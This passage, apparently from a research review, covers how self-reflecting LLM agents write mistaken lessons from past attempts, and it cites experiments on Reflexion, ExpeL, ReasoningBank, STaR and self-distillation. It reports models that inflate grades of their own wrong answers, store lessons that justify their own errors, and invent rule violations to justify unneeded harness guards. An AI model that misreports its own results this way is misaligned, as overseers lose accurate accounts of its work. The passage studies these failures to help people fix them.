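Readers with the failure lesson met the same failure twice, once in the report of the previous run and once in the lesson. This repetition could explain part of the effect, and the experiment can't rule that out because no reader saw a note that recorded the failure without interpreting it. Lessons written under the neutral instruction came from the same failed runs and had much less influence, which suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation. But those lessons may also have mentioned the failure less often. The obvious next control is a bare factual note, which Nakayashiki recommends.

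The experiment also covers only one lesson, read once. In a working agent, the lesson would be one of many, which could weaken its effect, or similar lessons could accumulate and reinforce it. The agent might also lack a complete log, and would then probably rely more on the lesson. The worlds are artificial too, with 16 kinds of task and always two tools whose reliability is known from hundreds of runs. Nobody has measured how often real agents face such a choice.

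Each model wrote one lesson per run and instruction, and gave one answer per condition. With 256 worlds, that is enough to establish the average, but no other group has repeated the experiment. The differences between models are the least certain result because the main test applied to the average of all 11 models.

### Repairing something that was never broken

An agent can also write lessons about failures that never happened. In some of the cases that Ye and colleagues examined, a bug in a benchmark's scoring marked correct attempts as failures, and the agent wrote spurious lessons to explain the supposed failures.

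Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related error under controlled conditions in *Phantom Guardrails*. Some systems let a model read records of past attempts and propose repairs to a harness, the software that surrounds a model and handles its inputs, tools and checks. The researchers built a case where the harness needed no repair.

The records describe a simple board game. Each set contains twelve games of four moves, with every move labeled legal or illegal. The model can switch on any of four additions to the harness. One repairs garbled moves, one adds comments to the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one, the guard, blocks violations of a "special rule". The guard actually targets illegal castling, which the program that generates the games cannot produce, so a real violation appears only if the researchers insert it by hand.

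Five models each made 12 proposals for three kinds of records:

- When the records contained inserted violations, the models switched on the guard in 60 of 60 runs.
- When all moves were legal and had no noticeable pattern, they switched it on in 0 of 60.
- When all moves were legal but some games happened to repeat a square, they switched it on in 15 of 60.

In one of the 15 runs, the model GLM 5.1 wrote that repeating a square "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and the labels given to the model marked the moves as legal.

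The inventions depended on three conditions. The pattern had to resemble a rule from familiar board games. Repeated squares that the researchers planted on purpose led to the guard in 13 of 60 runs, but moves along one column, along a diagonal or into the corners never did in 180 runs. The other two conditions concern the prompt, which originally announced "failing games" and did not say whether the labels covered every rule:

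| Prompt | Completeness of the rules not stated | Rules stated to be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Announces "failing games" | 15 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Announces "logged games" | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

In the "logged games" version, the prompt also called for warranted guards instead of guards that remove the failures. ReasoningBank's failure instruction contains the same kind of presupposition as the original prompt. The export agent's invented file size would also fit the pattern, since large files are a familiar reason for failed transfers. But Wang and colleagues did not test written lessons, so the parallel is only suggestive.

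Most of this evidence comes from GLM 5.1, which produced 11 of the 15 inventions. Qwen 3.7 Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro one, and the other two models none. Three further models added two cases in 36 runs. GLM 5.1's drop from 11 of 12 runs to none is far too large to be chance. The experiment shows that the error can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens in models generally.

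An earlier experiment by the same group, on computer security, initially gave a misleading result. Models appeared to build unnecessary defenses in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks, and other details made innocent material look suspicious. After the researchers corrected these flaws, models built unnecessary defenses in 12 of 60 runs when the text used security vocabulary and 9 of 60 when it didn't, a difference that chance could explain.

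### When accepted repairs stay

The unnecessary guard blocks no legal moves, so it does no visible damage. No score based on failures can reveal it, because the games contain no failures with or without the guard.

Wang and colleagues then let the models propose additions over four rounds. The system accepted any addition that did not lower the score and never removed one. The prompt no longer mentioned failing games and showed the models that the score was already perfect. The guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each contributed five. DeepSeek V4 Flash had never invented a violation when it made a single proposal, so the three conditions are not always necessary. Repeatedly asking for additions seems to create a similar pressure.

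If every harness acquires the guard with probability q per round, the share that has it after k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The measured q is about 0.05, which gives 19% after four rounds, close to the observed 11 of 60, and 64% after twenty. The twenty-round projection is doubtful, because two of the five models never added the guard in these runs and most of the additions came in the second round. But the share cannot fall as long as no harness removes the guard.

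A stricter system, which accepted only proposals that raised the score, still accepted the guard twice. The records now included some real failures, and the models proposed the guard together with two useful repairs. The repairs raised the score, so the system accepted all three changes.

Asking for evidence worked better. When a model had to name a game whose failure the guard would have prevented, and a program checked the claim, the guard was never added, while both useful repairs were added to all 60 harnesses. The program could check the claim because it could determine exactly which moves broke a rule. A claim like "the tool is unreliable" is harder to check.

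Letting models delete old repairs is unreliable when the record of what those repairs achieved is wrong. In a separate task, models given an accurate list of what each repair had achieved removed useless ones 94% of the time. When the list falsely described a useful repair as worthless, they removed that repair 96% of the time. They were following the list, much as the graders that Brown and colleagues tested followed a false expert verdict.

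Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend waiting until a failure has recurred before changing anything, because a single failed attempt doesn't show whether the cause is a random slip or a lasting fault. For a tool that fails independently in 15% of runs, requiring two failures in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm in any two given runs from 28% to about 2%. When the tool has really broken, the rule allows one more failed run before anything changes. The rule has to count only confirmed failures. Repeated squares appeared in three to five of the twelve games, so a model that mistook them for violations would have seen a recurring failure where there was none.

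## What builds up in the memories of agents that reflect

An agent that keeps its lessons over many attempts may later correct a bad one, or may continue to follow it and write similar lessons.

### Reflexion and ExpeL

Reflexion, the early system from 2023, has an agent retry a task it has failed:

1. The agent attempts the task with any reflections from earlier attempts in its prompt.
2. A source outside the agent reports whether the attempt succeeded. In a simulated household this is the simulator, and for a program it is a set of tests.
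3. If the attempt failed, a language model receives the trajectory and the news of the failure. It writes down what went wrong and a new plan.
4. The software adds this text to the prompt, resets the task and starts again.

According to *Honest Lying*, Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while GPT-4 without reflections solved 80%. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but many newer systems use the same loop. The loop depends on step 2 because the agent needs the report to know when to reflect and when to stop.

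ExpeL, from 2024, applies lessons across tasks. A language model turns trajectories into general rules and votes on them, and the agent receives the surviving rules with every new task. A mistaken rule could therefore affect every new task, not just one, as a mistaken reflection does in Reflexion. *Honest Lying* predicts this but tested only Reflexion.

### Reflections about the wrong object

*Honest Lying* reanalyzed public logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo running Reflexion in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks. On 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of an earlier one, and the paper calls such memories frozen. These 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because a task solved after a single reflection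 has no later reflections that could be copies.

None of the 121 reflections in the frozen memories mentioned the task's object. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator showed it the task again at every restart.

This zero may be unreliable. The paper's attempt counts for the 16 tasks add up to exactly 121, which suggests that the agent wrote one reflection after each failure and eventually solved every task, 12 of them within ten attempts. But according to the paper's summary, it solved none within ten. It would also be odd for an agent to put the mug in the coffee machine after writing 14 notes about a tomato, and the zero could also come from a mismatch between log entries and task names. When the researchers ran unmodified Reflexion again with GPT-4o mini, all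 142 reflections named the right object.

To test whether the memories did harm, the researchers repeated the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and erased the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, so the researchers classified those tasks as too hard for the model. But the listed counts suggest that the original agent, which kept its memory, solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts. Either the memory helped on those tasks or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. The direct evidence of harm therefore comes from two tasks and a model that is now several generations old.

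The paper attributes bad reflections to uninformative feedback and compares four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Feedback | Classified as frozen | Average share of near copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | 0.64 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.06 |
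| HumanEval (programming) | The test that failed | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0.59 |

The rate is lowest where the feedback is most specific, but the rows do not all measure the same thing. The HotpotQA reflections hardly repeated, and the 46 HotpotQA cases are questions that the agent never answered correctly. The tasks also differ in much more than their feedback. The contents of the WebShop reflections are more informative. In 121 of the 218 reflections in frozen memories, the agent gave only a symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, and did not say which of the customer's requirements the item failed to meet.

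A fairer test keeps the same tasks and changes the information in the reflection prompt. The researchers wrote a program that searched each ALFWorld trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions repeated in a loop. It pasted these into the prompt, together with the task and an instruction not to invent another interpretation. The reflections became less repetitive and more accurate. The share of near copies fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, though this is weak evidence of a better diagnosis because the new prompt restated the task. The agent's performance hardly changed. It solved three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory. On the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, the same approach gained one solution and lost another.

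### Lessons that defend a mistake

An agent can also store a lesson that endorses or justifies an error it made during the attempt. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Self-Confirmation Trap. In the paper's example, the rules of a task forbid paying for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so, and the system refuses. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

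The definition excludes an accurate record of a failure. It also excludes errors that first appear in the lesson, so the export agent's invented file size would not count.

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of writing lessons, using simulated retail customer-service tasks that had at least one failed attempt. Three annotators checked each lesson against the rules and the trajectories without knowing which method had produced it. The table also gives the agent's average success rate on new tasks in three kinds of customer service, which was 76.4% without memory.

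| Method | Lessons that endorse an error | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reflects on one attempt and stores the result | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank: a model first judges whether the attempt succeeded | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank with four attempts by one model, compared with each other | 11% | 81.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 5% | 85.1% |

In Execute-Distill-Verify, two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons, and the software stores a lesson only if both models that attempted the task approve it. The middle column shows percentages but not the number of lessons they are based on, so a method with a lower rate could still store more bad lessons if it stored more lessons overall.

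Stricter review also discards correct lessons. Of every 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson kept about 66 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Either reviewer alone would have kept 70 to 72 correct lessons and 6 to 8 wrong ones, so adding the second reviewer removed roughly one correct lesson for each wrong one. Whether the second reviewer is worth adding depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does.

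To measure the harm, Zhu and colleagues chose new retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed as bad. They ran 60 attempts with the lesson in place, 60 without it, and 60 with a corrected version:

| Lesson in the prompt | Agent repeated the error | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of attempts even without the lesson, so the lesson accounts for only part of the problem. Correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it, which suggests that a record of a mistake is useful if the diagnosis is right. These were selected cases, and the paper does not report how many different tasks the 60 attempts covered. The results therefore show that a bad lesson can change what an agent does, but not how much harm bad lessons do on average.

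### Grades that agents give themselves

Many systems store a grade with each attempt, but outside a benchmark there is often no correct answer to grade against. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini marked 54%. The method for determining which answers were correct varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

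The model grades the answer before it learns the truth, so a wrong grade is not hindsight bias. But the system can then treat that grade as the real result. A system like ReasoningBank applies its instruction for successes to any answer the model has marked as correct, even a wrong one.

Asadolahi and colleagues also modeled how such errors build up. Let p be the share of wrong answers among the memories that the agent trusts. The agent's error rate on new tasks is then

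e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate when all trusted memories are correct and κ is the effect of wrong ones. If the agent approves a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its correct ones, the share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

They measured these quantities on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent has to turn into database queries. The values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If memory had no effect on later answers, 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. But having 28% wrong memories raises the agent's error rate to 43%, which raises the share of wrong memories to 39%. Repeating the calculation raises that share to 43%, then 44%, and it settles at about 45%. The observed share was 42%.

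So the errors grew, but only up to a limit. The value of κ is less certain than the close match makes it look. The agent failed more often when it retrieved wrong memories, even among questions of similar rated difficulty. But similar questions may be hard for the same reason, so the agent might have failed whatever the memory contained.

Asking another model to grade the answers again helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the second grader's error is β times the original error plus unrelated noise. Let n be the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the original error. The largest share of the original error's variance that a correction can remove is then

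(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + n)

With n = 1, this is 50% if the grader's errors are unrelated to the original ones (β = 0), 20% if β = 0.5, and 0% if β = 1. In a test on 300 of Haiku's stored answers, the correlation between grade and truth was 0.22. Corrections by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, while those by the small GPT-5.4 nano lowered it to 0.06. A checker that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81.

The two reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify seem to have made different mistakes. One approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have approved about 13% of the wrong lessons, and they both approved 12%.

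Asadolahi and colleagues then corrected the grades on BIRD without using the correct answers. Their method, LUCID, downgrades a stored query if it crashes, returns nothing, or filters on a name that does not appear in the question. Such a name may come from another question's stored query. Over two runs, the agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with its own inflated grades in memory, and 56.9% with the corrected grades.

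### How closely agents copy what they retrieve

A wrong entry matters more if the agent copies it closely. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store past attempts as examples and write no reflections. One agent queried health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini.

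The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, so the rule for adding entries had a large effect:

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
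| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For the driving agent, the researchers also replaced the outputs in the retrieved examples with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this error-free version as it worked through the tasks, as one would expect if each copied error became an example for later attempts.

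Deleting memory entries that had led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%, but only because the deletion rule used the correct answers to judge the results. When a language model judged them instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

A deleted lesson can also come back through copying. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a wrong rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the software stores the trajectory, and a model later derives the same rule from it. Deleting the original rule leaves the trajectory in place. The paper's alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and results but no lessons. For each new task, it either shows the agent similar trajectories or has a model write guidance from them, and it discards the guidance afterward.

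They compared this with a version that kept the guidance for later tasks:

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance reduced success in all four cases, and much more for the weaker model. Even correct guidance could have this effect, because advice written for one task may not fit the next, and stored advice takes up space in the prompt that a trajectory could have used. The study found links between earlier rules and later ones, but it labeled rules as faulty because they occurred alongside lower success, which does not show that they caused it.

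### The same agent with different histories

Chance events early in a run affect which lessons an agent writes, and those lessons affect its later attempts. To see how much this matters, Ye and colleagues ran two memory systems three times each on three sets of web tasks with GPT-5 mini. The systems were ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts.

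Success rates varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks from a code-hosting website, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. But three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the 24 comparisons are not independent, because both memory systems were compared with the same runs without memory. With other models, variation increased about as often as chance would produce, in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

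The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, both systems did worse when the order was random. On VisualWebArena, a related set that also requires the agent to interpret images, Agent Workflow Memory lost about two points in random order, but ReasoningBank lost nothing:

| ReasoningBank with GPT-5 mini | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
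| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Memory, usual order | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Memory, first random order | 49.8% | 56.0% |
| Memory, second random order | 50.7% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, scores rose by an average of 1.5 points when tasks came in the usual order and fell by about 4.5 when the order was random. The usual order happens to begin with easier tasks, so an agent may fill its memory with sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones, though Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The 1.5-point gain was within ordinary variation, and after three more runs it was 1.4 points and still not statistically significant.

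Wrong grades cannot explain much of the loss, because the model that wrote the lessons received the benchmark's own verdict on every attempt. But it lacked information about the setting. It often recommended programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a web browser. In other lessons, it recommended asking the user for confirmation, which the test did not allow. An agent that followed this advice might wait until its time ran out.

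Ye and colleagues then gave the writer the scoring criteria and the error messages, and told it which kinds of advice to avoid. In the first random order, success rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent achieved without memory. Most of the loss remains unexplained.

### What reflective memory gained

Wang and colleagues also tested Reflexion and ExpeL with three newer models on three sets of tasks. They compared each system with ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion did better than ReAct in all nine combinations of model and task set, by margins of 0.3 to more than 25 percentage points. Its average success rate was 52.9%, compared with 40.6% for ReAct. ExpeL did better than ReAct in six combinations and worse in three. The largest drop was with Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, where ReAct succeeded 29.3% of the time and ExpeL 7.2%.

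An agent that retrieved only stored lessons succeeded in 49.0% of tasks on average, and one that retrieved only trajectories succeeded in 53.5%. Anti-Persistence reached 59.9%. The paper's title overstates the case against memory, since even lessons alone gave a higher average than ReAct.

*EDGE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with an older model, Qwen2.5 7B. Reflexion raised the model's success rate from 31.2% to 42.7% on ALFWorld and from 19.5% to 28.8% on WebShop. Reinforcement learning without any memory raised it to 82.1% and 70.1%, but adding an unfiltered memory to that training reduced the figures to 54.7% and 37.5%. EDGE therefore tests each stored experience during training by including it in half of a group of attempts and withholding it from the rest. Advice that helps a weak model can become useless once the model has learned the behavior, so EDGE keeps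 testing entries and discards those that no longer help.

The number of lessons in the prompt also affects an agent's score. In a supplementary test by Zhu and colleagues, an agent scored 78.1% without memory and 82.5% with one ReasoningBank lesson, but only 79.3% with three. With lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify, its score rose from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. The test doesn't show whether the extra ReasoningBank lessons were wrong or merely irrelevant.

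These gains are compatible with the losses on WebArena. Zhu and colleagues built the memory first and then froze it, so a mistake during the evaluation could not spread to later tasks. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the agent wrote new lessons throughout. Ye and colleagues also tested a third memory system on simulated office tasks, where it slightly lowered both models' success rates, from 24.5% to 22.3% and from 30.5% to 29.7%.

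### Hindsight or plain misdiagnosis

A bad lesson is evidence of hindsight only if the writer would have avoided the error without knowing the result. None of these studies tested that, and in some of them the writer did not know the true result at all:

| Study | What the model knew about the result | Problem measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Honest Lying* | The attempt had failed | The reflection does not name the right object |
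| Zhu and colleagues | Replies from the system, but no official verdict | The lesson endorses an error from the attempt |
| Asadolahi and colleagues | Its own opinion | The model grades a wrong answer as correct |
| Ye and colleagues | The benchmark's verdict | The lessons lower later success |

If the logs are reliable, the model that replaced a mug with a tomato seems to have failed to read the task. Knowing about the failure prompted it to write something, but gave it no reason to name a tomato. The advice to use a programming interface was given without knowing what the agent could do. The trap that Zhu and colleagues describe resembles choice-supportive bias, and a model could defend its own error in this way even without knowing the final result.

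One of the lessons that Ye and colleagues traced to scoring bugs looks like hindsight rationalization. A customer asked how much they had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent searched the order history, found nothing for that date and correctly answered $0.00. The benchmark's checker required the text "0" and marked the answer wrong. The model then wrote a lesson that purchases might be missing because the customer had used another account or checked out as a guest. Nothing in the trajectory suggested another account, so the model probably came up with this explanation because its correct answer had been marked wrong.

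Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by giving a model the same trajectory with the true result, the opposite result and no result, and checking each lesson against the trajectory. Nakayashiki's randomized chance outcomes come close to this for a choice between two tools, but nobody has done it for the long and varied trajectories in these studies. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. A model that misreads the task or doesn't know what the agent can do needs that information in its prompt, and hiding the result would not help. In the shopping case, the model already had the evidence it needed, and an instruction allowing it to question the verdict might have prevented the lesson.

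## Fine-tuning on explanations written with the answer in view

A model trained on explanations can pick up a habit of reasoning that can then appear in any later task, even one unrelated to the original attempts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early method for training on explanations written backward from a known answer.

### How STaR supplies the missing reasoning

STaR teaches a model to reason from questions that come with correct answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

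1. The model writes a rationale, meaning a short piece of step-by-step reasoning, and an answer for every question.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a new rationale.
3. The software keeps every rationale that ends in the correct answer and removes the hints from the prompts.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on what remains and use the result in the next round.

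Without step 2, the model would learn only from questions it can already answer and would eventually stop improving. Zelikman and colleagues call step 2 rationalization. They acknowledge that step 3 makes the data look "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

The STaR paper tested its method with GPT-J on CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, which contains school word problems. GPT-J is small by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

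| Training data | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the gain came from rationales that the model wrote without a hint. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points, or about eight problems, which chance could explain. It helped more with adding long numbers, because with it the model learned several lengths at once instead of one after another.

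### Right answers from poor reasoning

Step 3 treats a correct answer as a sign of good reasoning, but this sign is less reliable when guesses succeed more often. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts, always reaching the right answer, and guesses in the other 90%. If each question has five answer options, a fifth of the guesses are right, which is 18% of all attempts. Sound reasoning then accounts for only 10 of every 28 rationales that pass the check, or 36%, and the rest are lucky successes. If the answer is instead a number that guesses get right 1% of the time, sound reasoning accounts for 92% of the rationales that pass.

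Checking that an explanation ends with the correct answer is nearly useless when the answer is in the prompt, because the writer can end with it even if the reasoning doesn't support it. Zelikman and colleagues found some rationales that discussed the topic without supporting the answer, and others that only stated that the question implied it. They also tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's sampling more random. This produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and training on them made the model's written arithmetic meaningless.

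In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) check rationales with follow-up questions. Their method, CREST, has a model write 16 rationales for a multiple-choice question. The model then judges each option separately as right or wrong with one of the rationales in its prompt, and CREST discards rationales that lead to too many mistakes. This filter raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 64.4% to 66.1% on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission tests, and by less than a percentage point on two other sets. Further training on pairs of better and worse rationales raised ReClor accuracy to 69.5%, but a model trained on the correct options without rationales scored 77.4%.

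Follow-up questions are probably better at catching confused reasoning than rationalization. A coherent argument for one wrong option out of five leads to three correct judgments, because the judgments are wrong only for the option it supports and the true answer. On CommonsenseQA, about 60% of the rationales with wrong answers scored exactly three. A coherent argument for the right option should lead to five correct judgments, even if the writer saw the answer first.

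### What the writer knows and the trained model doesn't

Later researchers call the practice reverse chain-of-thought generation. As noted at the start, the writer draws the reasoning R from P(R | Q, A), where Q is the question and A the answer, but the trained model has to work from P(R | Q). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

A writer that followed this rule exactly would cause no extra harm. Its output would match what you get by writing many rationales without seeing the answer and keeping those that reach it, which is STaR without the hint. A language model with the answer in its prompt doesn't follow the rule. It continues the text it is given, and may write something it would almost never have written without the answer. For example, a solution could open with "let us try x = 7" because 7 turns out to work. A model trained on such solutions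 can learn to open with a confident choice of number, but it has no way to find the number a new problem needs.

Peng and colleagues measure a rationale's dependence on the answer in three ways. In their data the answer is a complete written response to a user's request, so it has its own vocabulary. Word overlap is

Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) / Σ idf(w) × count of w in A

The sums cover the answer's content words that don't appear in the question, and idf gives rare words more weight. The result is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that appears in the reasoning.

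The next measure is the drop in uncertainty during writing:

(1/T) Σ [H(next token | Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(next token | Q, A, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

H is entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. The formula compares a model that can't see the answer with one that can, at each of the T tokens. A large value means the reasoning contains steps that are predictable only to a reader who knows the answer.

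The last measure is how far the reasoning gives the answer away:

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability, in bits, of a token of the answer. If a model needs 2 bits per token to predict the answer from the question alone and 0.5 bits after reading the reasoning, the score is 0.75. This drop in uncertainty is the most direct measure of the mismatch. A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a valid proof also makes its conclusion easier to predict.

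### Why hiding the answer backfired

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a stronger version that included threats. They calibrated the scale for the scores below with reasoning written without the answer at the low end and the answer text itself at the high end.

| Instruction to the writer | Word overlap | Drop in uncertainty | Answer given away |
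|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more after being told not to, because they must keep checking for it. The scores don't test that explanation. Avoiding the obvious words may also force the writer to use less obvious ones that only a reader who knows the answer would expect.

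In the skeleton method, the writer first produces a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has a tag such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack" and a summary that omits specific values, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the skeleton into the full reasoning. The answer stays in the prompt throughout, and the writer sometimes leaks details into the skeleton. Peng and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a writer to follow the format reliably.

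They then fine-tuned several models on reasoning from each kind of writer, using 100,000 user requests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), conversations with several turns (MultiChallenge) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025):

| Source of the training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
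| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The paper reports gains of up to 10 points over the instructions to hide the answer, with gaps of about that size on AIME. Hiding the answer hurt results in long conversations but slightly improved the ArenaHard score, so greater dependence on the answer did not make training worse on every task.

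Before any of this training, the same model scored 70.0 on AIME, so even the best method left it 26 points worse at competition mathematics. Answer-visible reasoning may not be the main cause of the drop, because the requests contained little mathematics of that kind, and Peng and colleagues report no AIME result for a model trained on ordinary reasoning about the same requests. They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, with a smaller sample. Training on reasoning written without the answer gave a score of 45.2, training on answer-visible reasoning gave 44.0, and the skeleton method with a fine-tuned writer gave 55.1. On open-ended requests, then, showing the writer the answer lowered the score by about a point, and a better format raised it by more than that.

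### A teacher that has seen the solution

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The student copy sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher copy has the solution, or feedback on the attempt, in its prompt. At each token of the student's response, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token, and training moves the student's toward the teacher's:

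loss = Σ D(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, y is the student's response, c is the teacher's extra information, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, lists hindsight about the model's own failures as one possible form of c. According to the paper, the method is popular because it gives detailed feedback on every token, doesn't need a stronger model, and corrects the student in situations the student actually reaches.

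GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at one task and reinforces the better ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, describe a method called SDPO that had beaten GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming with much shorter responses. When Kim and colleagues applied SDPO to a broad set of mathematics problems, it made the models worse.

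A teacher that always succeeds may still be unable to improve its student. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which a correct response is a row of identical bits. The student picks bits at random, so with ten bits it succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's response and would write that bit in every position, so it would always succeed. But the student doesn't know the last bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's choices therefore average out to random bits, which the student already produces, so training changes nothing.

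### Losing the words of doubt

Kim and colleagues traced the damage in mathematics to a more specific cause. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 fairly hard problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that usually signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Words of doubt |
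|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution, without the thinking behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses would contain fewer words expressing doubt anyway, but their rate also fell, from about 1.4 to 0.5 per hundred tokens.

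They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 responses it had written without help or 800 it had written with the full solution in view. All 1,600 had correct answers. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On MATH500, an easier set, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, in the same order. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can reach a correct answer and still be bad training data.

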